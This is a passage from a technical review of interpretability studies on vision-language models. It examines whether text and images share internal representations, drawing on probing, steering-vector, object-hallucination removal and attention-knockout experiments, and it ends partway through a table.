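Several studies have found that models give wrong answers about images even when a probe can read the relevant information from their internal activations. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on very simple drawings, such as two circles that may or may not touch. The models did badly, but linear probes on image features from two small open models, taken before and after the adapter, reached at least 99.47 per cent accuracy on the circle task and a task about crossing lines. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) describes a similar result for the slant of a textured surface. From the encoder's first transformer layer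 onward, a linear probe explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in slant, yet the models could not report the slant without further training.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) traced the loss further downstream in two older models, using photographs of everyday objects. For BLIP-2, a probe scored 98.0 on the image encoder, 99.0 after the adapter and 57.6 on the language model's response vectors, while the written answers scored 38.0. Much of the decodable information was therefore lost inside the language model. For InstructBLIP, the probe still scored 95.0 on the response vectors, but the written answers scored only 70.0, so nearly all the information reached the response vectors but the answers didn't fully reflect it.

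Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made the most systematic comparison. They connected each of four image encoders to the language model Vicuna through an adapter and trained only the adapter. The encoder in each full model was therefore identical to the original, so any loss had to occur after it. They chose six tasks that need little knowledge beyond what is in the picture. In low-level matching, for example, the model sees one picture with a dot on it and a second picture of the same scene with four dots, and has to say which of the four marks the same point.

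To score the encoder alone, they compared its vector for the first dot's patch with the vectors for the four candidates and picked the most similar. Only the depth task needed a trained readout, so there is little risk that a probe learned the task itself. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv2, the best encoder on five of the six tasks.

| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
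|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Low-level matching | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching parts by function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Matching art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the odd 3D object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

Accuracy, averaged over the four encoders, was 15 to 45 percentage points lower for the full model than for the encoder alone. In several cases, the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one, and it tended to favour the same answer letters. Three ready-made models, whose developers had also trained the encoders for use with the language model, showed the same kind of drop.

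Fu and colleagues repeated the patch comparison for four of the tasks, using the visual tokens after the adapter and in every layer of the language model, and it mostly kept working. With DINOv2 it got sharply worse in the last layer on two tasks, but this can't explain the wrong answers, since no later computation uses the visual tokens from that layer. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little, so bad phrasing doesn't explain them either. According to the project's summary of *Hidden in plain sight*, retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the adapter. It also reduced the bias towards certain letters and improved the model's attention to the image.

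Fu and colleagues describe the information as "easily accessible", but their test of the encoder starts with the right patches already picked out and compares them by a rule that the researchers supplied. The full model has to find the dots, work out which letter belongs to which dot, and make the comparison itself. It may fail at any of these steps even if it can read the visual tokens.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) found that deeper layers often attend to the part of the image that contains the answer, even when the model answers incorrectly. It also found that masking the image to highlight these regions improved accuracy in models from four families without any training.

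### How many errors come from unused evidence

Veikherman and colleagues tried to measure how often a model's visual tokens contained the evidence for the right answer when the model answered wrongly. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" and gave them 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes to choose from in the prompt. LLaVA got 39.2 per cent wrong.

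Their probe reports evidence only if two tests succeed. The attribute test uses the rank measure described earlier to check whether visual tokens on the object rank the correct colour word above competing ones. The object test checks whether the model's vectors link the object to its location in the image. One version ranks the object's name against the whole vocabulary and trains a classifier to distinguish patches inside the object's box from those outside. Another uses attention from the object's name in the question to the box. Attention worked better, and the best combined areas under the ROC curve, 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, depend on it, so only the attribute half of these two results concerns vocabulary directions. The paper doesn't state which object test produced its estimates of unused evidence.

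Those estimates are the ones given earlier, 84.4 per cent of errors for LLaVA and 70.0 per cent for Qwen. (Elsewhere the paper gives 86.5 per cent for LLaVA on unaltered images, without explaining the difference.)

#### The bounds

A probe makes mistakes in both directions, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived limits for the true share $\mu$ of errors with evidence. They altered each picture in two ways that shouldn't change the right answer. Adding noise inside the object's box weakens the evidence, and blurring everything outside the box highlights it. Let $m$ be the fraction of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original picture, $m_-$ the fraction after the noise, and $m_+$ the fraction after the highlighting. Then

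$$1 - \frac{m}{m_-} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{1-m}{1-m_+}$$

Suppose, using invented rates, that the probe finds no evidence in 20 per cent of errors with the original pictures, 80 per cent after the noise and 5 per cent after the highlighting. The lower limit assumes that when evidence is absent, the probe finds none at least as often as it does after the noise, which is 80 per cent of the time. If more than a quarter of the errors lacked evidence, they alone would push the rate for the original pictures above 20 per cent, so at least 75 per cent of the errors have evidence. The upper limit assumes that when evidence is present, the probe detects it at least as often as it does after the highlighting, which is 95 per cent of the time. Since the probe detected evidence in 80 per cent of the errors, at most 0.80/0.95, or about 84 per cent, can have it.

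The lower limits mentioned earlier, 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen, come from this formula. The upper limits are not very informative, because blurring the background barely changed the probe's results.

The limits depend on those two assumptions, which no one can check directly because we can't observe whether the evidence is truly present. The assumption behind the lower limit could fail for a banana. Noise hides both the colour and the fruit, but in a clean picture the visual tokens might lack the colour and still encode "banana", which could be enough to lift "yellow" above the other colour words. The probe would then fail to find evidence less often when it is truly absent than when noise hides it. If that failure rate for truly absent evidence were 50 per cent in the worked example instead of 80, the lower limit would fall from 0.75 to 0.60.

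The probe responds to what is visible. As the noise in the box increased from 0 to 90 per cent, the share of LLaVA's original errors with detectable evidence fell from 86.5 to 10.4 per cent, and LLaVA's error rate rose from 39.2 to 74.7 per cent.

#### Two reasons for caution

A probe can find evidence for the right answer even when the evidence for a wrong answer is stronger. If the right answer is "red" but "green" ranks first on every patch and "red" second, "red" still beats nine of its ten rivals and scores 0.9, which could be enough for the probe to report evidence for red. If the model then answers "green", it may still have used its visual tokens correctly.

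The labels are also flawed, because the researchers merged "octagonal" into "triangular" and "beige" into "white" to keep the lists of options short. A model that doesn't call an octagonal sign triangular is therefore marked wrong. The probe learned from the same merged labels, so it may well find evidence for "triangular" in that model. Some of the measured unused evidence is probably a disagreement about words. Correcting these problems could lower the percentages a good deal, but the problems would have to be very large to overturn the finding that unused evidence is common, especially since Fu and colleagues reached the same finding by a different method.

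#### Raising attention to the object

If the evidence is present but the model doesn't use it, increasing its attention to the object should help. Veikherman and colleagues added a constant $\alpha = 2$ to the attention scores from every question token to the visual tokens in the object's box, in every layer, before the softmax. This multiplies the weight of those visual tokens by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before normalisation. A box that had 5 per cent of the attention would then have about 28 per cent.

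The change corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12 per cent of those where it had not. It also made 4.74 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate where the probe had found evidence supports the diagnosis, though about three quarters of those errors remained. The corrections where the probe had found no evidence suggest that it misses some, or that the change also helps in other ways.

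This tests the causal effect of where the model attends, not of the word direction. Attention passes on a transformed version of the whole visual token, including any part outside the text basis. In one example, the answer changes from "wood" to "glass". The correction may have come from the direction for the word "glass" or from a purely visual direction for the same material. Removing the word direction while raising attention would help distinguish these explanations, but Veikherman and colleagues didn't try this.

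### Why errors don't settle what happens on correct answers

The 84.4 per cent figure describes only the questions that the model got wrong, so it does not show that the model ignores word-like information in general, which would be evidence against a shared code. Suppose LLaVA answers 1,000 questions and gets 392 wrong, in line with its error rate. Suppose also that it relies entirely on word directions and answers correctly whenever attention reaches the object. The 392 errors are then mostly cases in which attention went elsewhere, and in about 331 of them a probe would find the right word unused in the visual tokens.

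A model that never uses the word directions, and gets its 608 correct answers from some other part of the vectors, could produce the same 331 cases when it errs. The error figures are therefore compatible with a model that always depends on word directions when it succeeds and with one that never does. Telling them apart would require intervening on the word directions for questions that the model answers correctly.

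*VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models perform much better on things that have names than on things that don't, even though probes find enough information in the internal vectors in both cases. Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. The paper's explanation is that the model maps a visual entity to a label and then compares labels instead of visual detail. Word-like representations therefore likely contribute to correct answers somewhere in the model, but not necessarily at the image positions. The name could first arise at a text position, after attention has collected information from the image in some other format. In that case, the model wouldn't use the word directions in the visual tokens.

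## Steering the model's account of an image with directions taken from text

If text and images share a code, a direction for "pizza" computed from the word should change what the model writes about a photograph in much the same way as one computed from photographs of pizza. This is the most direct test of a shared code, because the outcome depends on how the model's later layers use the direction rather than on whether an analyst can find it.

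In case C of the earlier example, the model ignores the text direction, so adding the text difference between cat and dog to the image dog doesn't change the answer. Adding the image difference, (2, 2, 0), turns (−1, −1, 5) into (1, 1, 5), which is the image cat, and the answer changes to "cat". In case B the text and image differences are identical, so adding either one has the same effect.

A text-derived vector's failure is informative only if an image-derived vector succeeds in the same model and at the same positions, because any vector can fail if it is added too late.

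### Vectors from photographs

Rajaram and colleagues tried both kinds of vector on LLaVA-NeXT 7B. For the image-derived kind, they drew random pairs of ImageNet classes and treated one class as the source and the other as the target. They averaged the visual tokens of each picture at layer $l$, then averaged over the pictures of each class and subtracted:

$$r^l(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^l(I), \qquad v^l = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{I \in P} r^l(I) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{I \in N} r^l(I)$$

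Here $I$ is a picture with $n$ visual tokens, $P$ is the set of pictures of the target class, and $N$ is the set of pictures of the source class. They then gave the model a picture of the source class and added $\alpha v^l$ to every visual token at the same layer, varying the strength $\alpha$.

The main text describes 50 class pairs, while the appendix describes 200. For each picture, the model answered nine questions in up to 200 tokens. Some simply asked for a description, while others asked how large the main subject typically is or how one might explain the picture to a child. Three of the nine named the source class, the target class or both.

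GPT-4o-mini scored every answer for coherence and for how far it had moved towards the target class, and the researchers rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1. A flawless description of a target picture would get the top score on both. An empty answer would get the lowest score for coherence and a neutral one for steering. The coherence score is necessary because a vector that is too strong usually ruins the text.

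The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's grades against the judgments of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For coherence, they drew 600 answers from across the range of grades, including 100 from the unsteered model, and ten people judged which answer in each pair was better. For steering, people read an answer and chose the closest of four classes (the target, the source and two distractors). The human choices closely followed GPT-4o-mini's scores in both cases.

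The image-derived vectors worked, especially in the earlier layers. Part of the original scene typically survived in the model's description, as it did when the "pizza" vector turned the hay bales into a picnic. When steered towards "pizza", the model described a photograph of a live chicken first as a roast chicken and then as a pizza. When steered towards "backpack", it described two lions first as two people in lion costumes and then as two people wearing backpacks.

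These vectors encode more than a class name. When Rajaram and colleagues steered the model's description of a basketball player towards "lemon", it first described someone in a yellow top holding a yellow object, possibly a lemon. At greater strength, the description no longer mentioned the fruit and kept only the bright yellow top. An average over photographs of lemons includes their colour, and presumably also typical backgrounds and lighting.

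### Vectors from the names of the classes

The text-derived vectors came in two versions. One uses the rows of the unembedding matrix for the class names:

$$v = \frac{w_A - w_B}{\lVert w_A - w_B \rVert}$$

where $w_A$ belongs to the target's name and $w_B$ to the source's. The other version runs the names through the language model as text and takes the residual stream at the layer in question. As before, the researchers added the result to the visual tokens at several strengths.

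Neither version steered the model better than random vectors did, and the image-derived vectors far outperformed both. Rajaram and colleagues answer "Not really" to the question of whether text-derived features can steer image representations. They published these scores only as plots.

This is good evidence against a shared code for ImageNet classes in this model. The image-derived vectors show that steering can work at these positions, and the random vectors show how much effect an arbitrary disturbance has. We would expect this pattern in case A, where text and images use unrelated directions, or in case C, but not in case B.

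Kravets and colleagues found a similar result. When they edited image patches along text features, models with ordinary adapters rarely described a different object. This is not a strict replication, because they edited only the patches inside the object's outline, and long visual tokens may have weakened the edits. Still, the results agree across different language models and different ways of finding the text direction.

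The comparison in LLaVA-NeXT was not quite even, however. The image-derived vectors are averages over many visual tokens and many pictures, which cancels out the peculiarities of any single photograph. The text-derived vectors come from bare class names, which also carry information about their spelling, grammar and other meanings. For example, ImageNet has separate "crane" classes for the bird and the machine, but a vector computed from the name alone is the same for both. An average over many captions that mention pizza, minus an average over captions that mention hay, would be a closer counterpart to the image-derived vector.

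Rajaram and colleagues explain this differently, arguing that textual features become common only in later layers, when the model has stopped using the visual tokens for its descriptions. The LatentLens results raise some doubt about this, since in small models many visual tokens at the input were already close to text vectors with a fitting meaning.

### Removing invented objects from captions

The two text-derived vectors were modelled on the work of Jiang and colleagues, who had reported success with text directions the year before. They wanted to stop LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP from mentioning objects that are not in the picture. To get a direction $t$ for an object, they ran its name through the language model and took the residual stream at the name's last token. They then edited every visual token $h$ at one layer:

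$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{h \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\,t \quad \text{if } h \cdot t > 0$$

The edit left visual tokens with a negative dot product unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula deletes the component along $t$. Jiang and colleagues used 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA, which reverses the component. If a visual token has a component of 2 along the direction for "car", a weight of 1 changes it to 0, while a weight of 3.5 changes it to −5. The LLaVA edit therefore pushes the token away from the word, which makes it more similar to adding a steering vector than the term "removal" suggests.

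They applied this to 5,000 pictures from COCO. When they edited one object at a time, 83.3 per cent of the invented objects disappeared from InstructBLIP's captions and 86.0 per cent from LLaVA's. When they edited all the invented objects in a picture together, about three quarters disappeared. The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 54.1 to 33.2 per cent for InstructBLIP and from 51.1 to 35.5 per cent for LLaVA. Those drops are smaller than expected from the removal rates, so the new captions probably contained some other invented objects. The number of correctly named objects hardly changed.

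In that experiment the researchers knew from human annotations which objects were invented. The better-known figure, a reduction of up to 25.7 per cent, comes from a more realistic test in which they had to infer this from the internal confidence described earlier. They removed every object that scored below 0.2 in InstructBLIP or below 0.1 in LLaVA. Across 500 pictures, the number of invented objects fell from 564 to 419 for InstructBLIP (25.7 per cent) and from 583 to 444 for LLaVA (23.8 per cent). The comparison is fair because Jiang and colleagues used beam search, a method of text generation that keeps several candidate sentences in play, for both the original models and their own method.

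The results for real objects matter more for a shared code. When Jiang and colleagues used the same method on objects that the model had named correctly, only 16.2 per cent disappeared from InstructBLIP's captions and 6.9 per cent from LLaVA's. If the model identified a dog mainly from the direction of the word "dog", reversing that direction in every visual token should usually remove the dog from the caption. The researchers infer that invented objects are more weakly represented in the visual tokens and are therefore easier to remove. Real objects may instead have a second, purely visual representation that the edit does not change, as in case C.

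Real objects may be easier to remove than they appeared, because the researchers chose the layers and weights for removing invented objects and rejected any settings that reduced the number of correct ones. Settings chosen for removing real objects would probably remove more of them.

Jiang and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. This is a serious omission because invented objects disappear easily. Switching InstructBLIP from beam search to greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word each time, reduced the number of invented objects from 564 to 512 without changing the visual tokens. An arbitrary change to those tokens might also remove many invented objects. But it seems unlikely to remove one particular object more than 80 per cent of the time and leave the correct ones in place, so the word direction probably has some effect of its own, though we don't know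 how large.

### Vectors from a text-only language model

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took their steering directions from the text-only language models on which vision-language models had been built. These language models had never processed an image.

They began with colours. They took the feature for "red" from a sparse autoencoder trained on the text-only Gemma-2-9B and added it to the visual tokens of PaliGemma2-10B, which is built on that model, as it viewed a uniform yellow-orange picture. As they increased the strength, "orange" became the most likely answer and peaked at a strength of 50. Beyond 75, "red" became the most likely. In the same way, the answer changed from green through teal to blue, and from purple through pink to red.

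This is a direct success for text-derived vectors, because the edit affected only visual tokens and the property it changed was in the picture. The intermediate colours suggest, but don't prove, that the model combined the added direction with what it had taken from the image. The word "orange" is also related to "yellow" and "red", so a mixture of two word directions could favour it without any visual processing. The evidence consists of four colour changes, with vectors from selected layers and no random vectors for comparison.

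#### Spatial relations and counting

In their main experiments, Gan and colleagues measured accuracy on questions about images. For each of four broad concepts, including spatial relations and counting, they wrote 20 sentences and marked one word in each, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table". Their most successful vector, the mean shift, is the average activation for the marked words minus the average for the other words in the same sentences. They also tried averages of autoencoder features and directions from linear probes.

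For each model, the researchers tested combinations of 16 layers and six strengths on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, then evaluated the best combination on 150 other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about spatial relations for each place where they added the mean shift vector.

| Model | No steering | Text positions | Image positions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
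| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

The largest gain was 7.3 percentage points, reached both by editing text positions in PaliGemma2-3B and by editing text and image positions together in Idefics3. For PaliGemma2-3B, this is a relative improvement of 9.6 per cent, or 11 more correct answers out of 150. Editing the visual tokens alone changed the score by 2.7, −0.7 and 3.3 points, which is four more correct answers, one fewer and five more. With only 150 questions, the standard error of a score near 76 per cent is about 3.5 points.

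The largest gain on counting was 3.3 points, or five questions. The abstract attributes it to the mean shift, but according to the results it came from applying the autoencoder vector to PaliGemma2-3B at both kinds of position. The mean shift gained at most 2.7 points on counting.

Some gains on other datasets were much larger. On CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the mean shift raised Idefics3's counting accuracy from 59.8 to 94.0 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain was 29.1 to 39.1 points, so chance can't explain it. But the researchers used a small validation set to choose whether to steer at image positions, text positions or both, and the published results don't separate these options. Unsteered Idefics3 also did better on the harder Super-CLEVR (66.5 per cent) than on CLEVR, an oddity that Gan and colleagues note. Something other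 than poor recognition of the shapes may have lowered the model's accuracy on CLEVR, and the vector may have corrected that.

Even a reliable gain of this kind would be weak evidence of a shared code for the contents of a picture. A vector for "pizza" should make the model describe a pizza, but a vector for counting favours no particular number, since it comes from "three", "five" and other number words together. It may only make the model attend more to quantity. The effects weren't specific either, because the vector for attributes such as "red" and "beautiful" also improved answers about spatial relations. Gan and colleagues found that written instructions to focus on the relevant concept helped much less than their vectors, but they didn't compare the vectors with random ones.

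### Replacing patches of colour with words

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim for a shared code. Its name refers to a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines what the different senses contribute to a concept. Wu and colleagues propose that the middle layers of a language model do something similar, representing inputs with the same meaning close together, whether they are English, Chinese, computer code, images or sounds. They also propose that English words serve as reference points in these layers because English dominates the training data.

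Steering works well across languages. Steering Llama-3 with the difference between the vectors for the English words "Good" and "Bad" changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as effectively as steering with the corresponding Spanish and Chinese words.

For images they used Chameleon-7B. This model has no separate language model or adapter, because its developers trained one network on text and images together from the start. The pictures contained two plain colours. At the positions of one colour, Wu and colleagues replaced the visual tokens from layer $\ell$ onward with a difference of unembedding vectors:

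$$h_i^{l} = w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}} \quad \text{for all } l \ge \ell$$

If a picture was red and blue, for example, the researchers could replace the blue patches with "green" minus "blue" and ask the model which two colours the picture contained. Only the answer "red and green" counted as a success. At the best layer, more than 80 per cent of the 48 cases succeeded.

Leaving the other colour unchanged is a sensible control, because a crude push towards the word "green" might make the model output "green" for both colours, which would count as a failure. But the control doesn't rule out that the model processes "green" as a word. After the edit, the blue patches contain no image information from layer $\ell$ onward, only the same word direction repeated in each patch. The model could then answer correctly by combining that word with the other colour, which still comes from the image.

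Wu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, replying that Chameleon only processes complete images of a fixed size, so an input that is half picture and half text would be far outside its training. That makes the success more impressive, since it means the model can use word directions at image positions, but it doesn't show that the model uses them when it processes an ordinary patch of green.

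Another of their results gives some reason to think it doesn't. When they applied the logit lens to photograph patches in Chameleon, the correct object label beat a random label at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. So word directions can steer Chameleon even though its visual tokens hardly contain them, at least for objects. This is the reverse of a direction that an analyst can read but the model doesn't use. It resembles the dormant pathway described earlier, where an intervention activates a mechanism that images normally don't. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the logit lens test concerned objects and the steering concerned colours.

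In LLaVA, by contrast, up to about 20 per cent of the patches of a plain colour decoded to the name of that colour. Wu and colleagues didn't try to steer LLaVA, so their study doesn't show whether directions taken from text can steer a model with an adapter.

Their experiment with sound has a better control than the one with colours. They played animal noises to SALMONN, an audio-language model, and asked whether the animal was a mammal. They then added the unembedding vector for another animal's name and subtracted the one for the original animal's name. Changing a mammal to a non-mammal in this way made "yes" less likely, and the reverse edit made it more likely. The model can't produce this result by repeating the added name, because the answer is "yes" or "no".

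### Task vectors from text examples

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, studied whether text and images share a representation of the task the model is supposed to do. For example, a prompt might list several countries with their capitals, each in the form "Greece : Athens", and the model has to infer that it should name capitals. Earlier research on text-only models had found that the vector at the last separator, just before the answer, summarises the task. Researchers call this vector a task vector.

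Luo and colleagues computed task vectors from five text examples. They then gave the model a picture without instructions or examples and replaced the vector at the separator after the picture with the task vector from the same layer. If the model represents a task the same way for text and images, a task vector from examples of countries and their capitals should make it name the capital of the country in the picture. The researchers tried six tasks, such as giving an animal's Latin name or a food's colour. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

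| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Most common answer in the examples | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Text examples in the prompt | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Task vector from text examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Task vector from image examples | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The task vector from text scored higher than the full set of text examples in every model. It also scored higher than the vector from image examples in both models that could handle such examples. The researchers suggest that image examples give a noisier vector because the model first has to recognise what they show. Even vectors from the original text-only language models worked when inserted into the corresponding vision-language models, scoring 0.37 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.52 for Idefics2.

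This is convincing evidence that text and images share a representation of the task. But it doesn't show that "Greece" has the same direction in a visual token as in a word, because the edit takes place at a text position after the picture. The model only has to identify the country by the time it answers, and it can do so with purely visual directions that attention translates when it moves the information to the separator.

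Luo and colleagues' own results support this reading. In a middle layer of Idefics2, the task vectors clustered by task, whether they came from text or images. In the same layer, the vectors at the positions of the examples were much more clearly divided by modality. They conclude that the model keeps separate representations for the two modalities in the context and combines them in the task vector.

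### Which differences could explain the results

The experiments differ in so many ways that most of them don't contradict one another.

| Study and model | Positions edited | Layer | Source of the direction | Edit | Concept | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT | All image positions | Several, best early | Photographs of two classes | Add | ImageNet class | Human check of the grader |
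| Rajaram and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT | All image positions | One at a time | Class names: unembedding or activations | Add | ImageNet class | Random vectors, image-derived vectors |
| Jiang and colleagues, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 | All image positions | 1 and 19 | Activations for the object's name, layers 2 and 21 | Remove and reverse | Mostly invented objects | Real objects, other decoding methods |
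| Gan and colleagues, PaliGemma2-10B | All image positions | 17 to 20 | Text autoencoder feature | Add | Colour | None |
| Gan and colleagues, three models | Image, text or both | Best of 16 | Text-only language model | Add | Spatial relations, counting | Written instructions |
| Wu and colleagues, Chameleon | Image positions of one colour | From one layer to the last | Unembedding | Replace | Colour | Second colour left alone |
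| Luo and colleagues, three models | One text position after the image | Best on validation set | Activations after text examples | Replace | Task | No task given, examples in the prompt |

Where the edit is made explains part of the disagreement. The task vectors and the largest CV-Bench gains depend on changes at text positions, where even a model with entirely separate codes for text and images would have to produce words. One text-derived vector can therefore work at text positions and another fail on visual tokens without contradiction.

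Jiang's method also worked mostly on objects that aren't in the picture. If the model reports a nonexistent car because it associates streets with cars, that car's trace in the visual tokens may well be more word-like than the trace of a car the encoder detected. For real objects, text directions had little effect in Jiang's tests on LLaVA, as in Rajaram's study.

The results for colours conflict with those for object classes. Gan and Wu both changed the colour a model reported by adding or inserting text directions at image positions. Text and images may share directions for colours but not for most objects. That would fit Veikherman and colleagues' finding that the word directions for colours sort visual tokens very accurately. There are only a few basic colours and their names are common words, whereas changing the reported object from hay to pizza involves shape, texture and setting,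 which a single word may not specify.

The results might also conflict because the researchers measured success differently. The colour experiments only check a short answer for the inserted word or a closely related one. Rajaram's questions also cover size, purpose and surroundings, so the model has to treat the new object as something in the picture. A text direction could be strong enough to change a single word and still fail that test. None of the colour experiments included a question like the one about mammals. One such test would be to show the model a green banana, steer the model towards "yellow" and ask whether the banana is ripe.

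The models also differ. Chameleon learned text and images together, so it had more opportunity to develop shared directions than a language model that received images later. In PaliGemma2, image and question positions attend to each other, so the visual tokens can depend on the question, which they can't in LLaVA. Neither colour experiment used a LLaVA-type model, and Rajaram's experiment used only one.

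Steering strength is a further complication, because a strength that suits one model could be fifty times too weak for another. Gan and colleagues tried strengths between 10 and 60 for unit-length vectors in PaliGemma2 but between 0.2 and 1.2 in Idefics3, whose internal vectors are much shorter. Rajaram and colleagues tried several strengths, so a poorly chosen strength is a less likely reason for their negative result.

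Most of the positive results lack random vectors as a control. Repeating Jiang's and Gan's experiments with random directions of the same length would show how much of the improvement depends on the word's meaning. Directions from the names of unrelated objects would be an even better control, because they would also reveal any general benefit from adding or removing a word-like direction.

The negative result may also depend on which layer the text activations came from, which has not been tested. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input often lie closest to text vectors from layer 8 or later. Rajaram and colleagues took their text activations from the same layer that they edited. In the early layers, where steering works best, those activations may still resemble those of isolated words. A vector averaged over middle-layer activations from many captions might steer LLaVA-NeXT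 when added to visual tokens in the early layers, even though bare class names did not. If that failed too, the case against a shared code for objects would be much stronger.

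## At which layers the model reads the visual tokens

Rajaram and colleagues attributed the failure of their text-derived vectors to timing. Visual tokens look most like vocabulary words in late layers. If the model extracts the information it uses from those tokens in earlier layers, it can't be using their late, word-like form to describe a picture.

Text positions get information about the image through attention, so researchers can find where this happens by damaging the visual tokens, or blocking attention to them, at chosen layers.

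Even if the model reads the visual tokens before they look most like text, it could still be using word directions to read them. Suppose that "the" always scores 3 on a patch of a cat, while the score for "cat" starts at 0 and rises by 1 every seven layers. The logit lens gives "the" until layer 21 and "cat" afterwards. But the direction for "cat" was already present at layer 7, and an attention step at layer 12 could have used it. The timing argument holds only if the word directions are missing, or too weak to matter, in the layers where the model reads the image.

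### Replacing an object's patches

Neo and colleagues first asked which visual tokens LLaVA-1.5 needs to identify an object. They chose COCO pictures with fewer than four labelled objects, in which the target was small (about 2 to 4 per cent of the image) and appeared only once. They kept a picture only if the model recognised the object in the original but not when noise covered the object. This left 4,318 pictures in which the model could not guess the object from its surroundings.

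They then replaced chosen visual tokens with an average token before the first layer of the language model. The model had to describe the picture, say whether the object was there, or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The open questions came from a separate, hand-made set of 100 pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct identifications that the model lost.

| Visual tokens replaced | Average number | Descriptions | Yes/no questions | Open questions |
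|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 12.6 | 33.33 | 15.38 | 33.33 |
| Object and adjacent patches | 33.4 | 71.79 | 51.28 | 86.67 |
| Object and patches up to two steps away | 60 | 76.92 | 64.10 | 92.22 |
| Highest attribution scores | 40 | 48.72 | 35.90 | 50.00 |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.13 | 0.00 | 3.33 |
| Random | 40 | 2.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The attribution scores estimate how much each visual token contributes to a "yes" answer. The researchers also replaced the unusually long vectors to test whether the model relies on a few background patches where the image encoder stores a summary of the whole picture, but this did little damage. LLaVA-Phi, a related model, lost 82.89, 86.48 and 96.23 per cent on the three tasks when they replaced the object and its adjacent patches.

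The LLaVA-1.5 figures for descriptions and yes/no questions may come from far fewer than 4,318 pictures. Apart from the random baseline, each figure is a multiple of 1/39 (28/39 is 71.79 per cent), which suggests a sample of about 39. Even with a sample that small, the difference from random replacement is much too large to be chance.

The researchers had selected pictures in which the object's pixels matter, so we would expect the model to need information from them. The new finding is that most of the information the model needed stayed in or next to the object's own patches, even though the image encoder had processed the intact picture and could have spread the information across all 576 visual tokens.

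This result doesn't show which code those patches use, because replacing a patch's vector with an average removes everything specific to that patch, including any word direction and any purely visual one. In case C from the earlier example, it would remove both the text coordinate that the model ignores and the visual coordinate that it reads. The experiment also doesn't show at which layer the model reads the patches, because the replacement happens before the first layer.

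### Zeroing the whole image partway through

Rajaram and colleagues directly tested at which layers LLaVA-NeXT reads the visual tokens. They set every visual token to zero at one layer, let the model continue, and had GPT-4o-mini score the resulting description for coherence. Setting the tokens to zero at an early layer made the description incoherent. The effect fell steeply at later layers and was negligible after layer 12 of 32.

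Zeroing the visual tokens at a given layer removes the image from their positions in all later layers, because information can't flow back to them from the text positions. Earlier layers are unaffected, so the model can still use the image through them when it generates each new word of the description. If the description stays accurate, the model doesn't need the visual tokens from later layers.

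But a model can call a dog a horse in perfect English, so coherence scores don't measure accuracy. To check the scores against human judgments, the researchers asked people to pick the more grammatical answer. The experiment therefore shows that LLaVA-NeXT can write fluently without its visual tokens after layer 12, but not that it can still describe the picture correctly.

The steering results are better evidence because their scores also depended on content. Vectors computed from photographs had less effect in deeper layers, as expected if the model has already done most of its reading by then. This decline does not establish that there is a layer after which visual tokens stop mattering.

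Edits by Jiang and colleagues suggest that visual tokens matter until later layers in LLaVA-1.5. Changing these tokens at layer 19 of 32 removed most of the invented objects from the model's captions, which could only happen if the model still read the tokens after that layer. A coherence score would not reflect this change, since a caption without an invented object is just as fluent as one with it.

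### Blocking attention to the image

Attention knockout leaves the visual tokens intact but prevents chosen positions from reading them. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$ at some layer, the analyst changes one entry of the mask in the attention formula:

$$M_{rc} = -\infty$$

The softmax then gives position $c$ a weight of zero and divides its share among the rest. If three positions had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

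Neo and colleagues began the model's answers to their open questions with "It is a", so that the next word would be the object. They then blocked attention from the last position to parts of the image. In the table, 1 means that performance didn't change, and 0 means that every answer became wrong.

| Patches hidden from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
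| Object and adjacent patches | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
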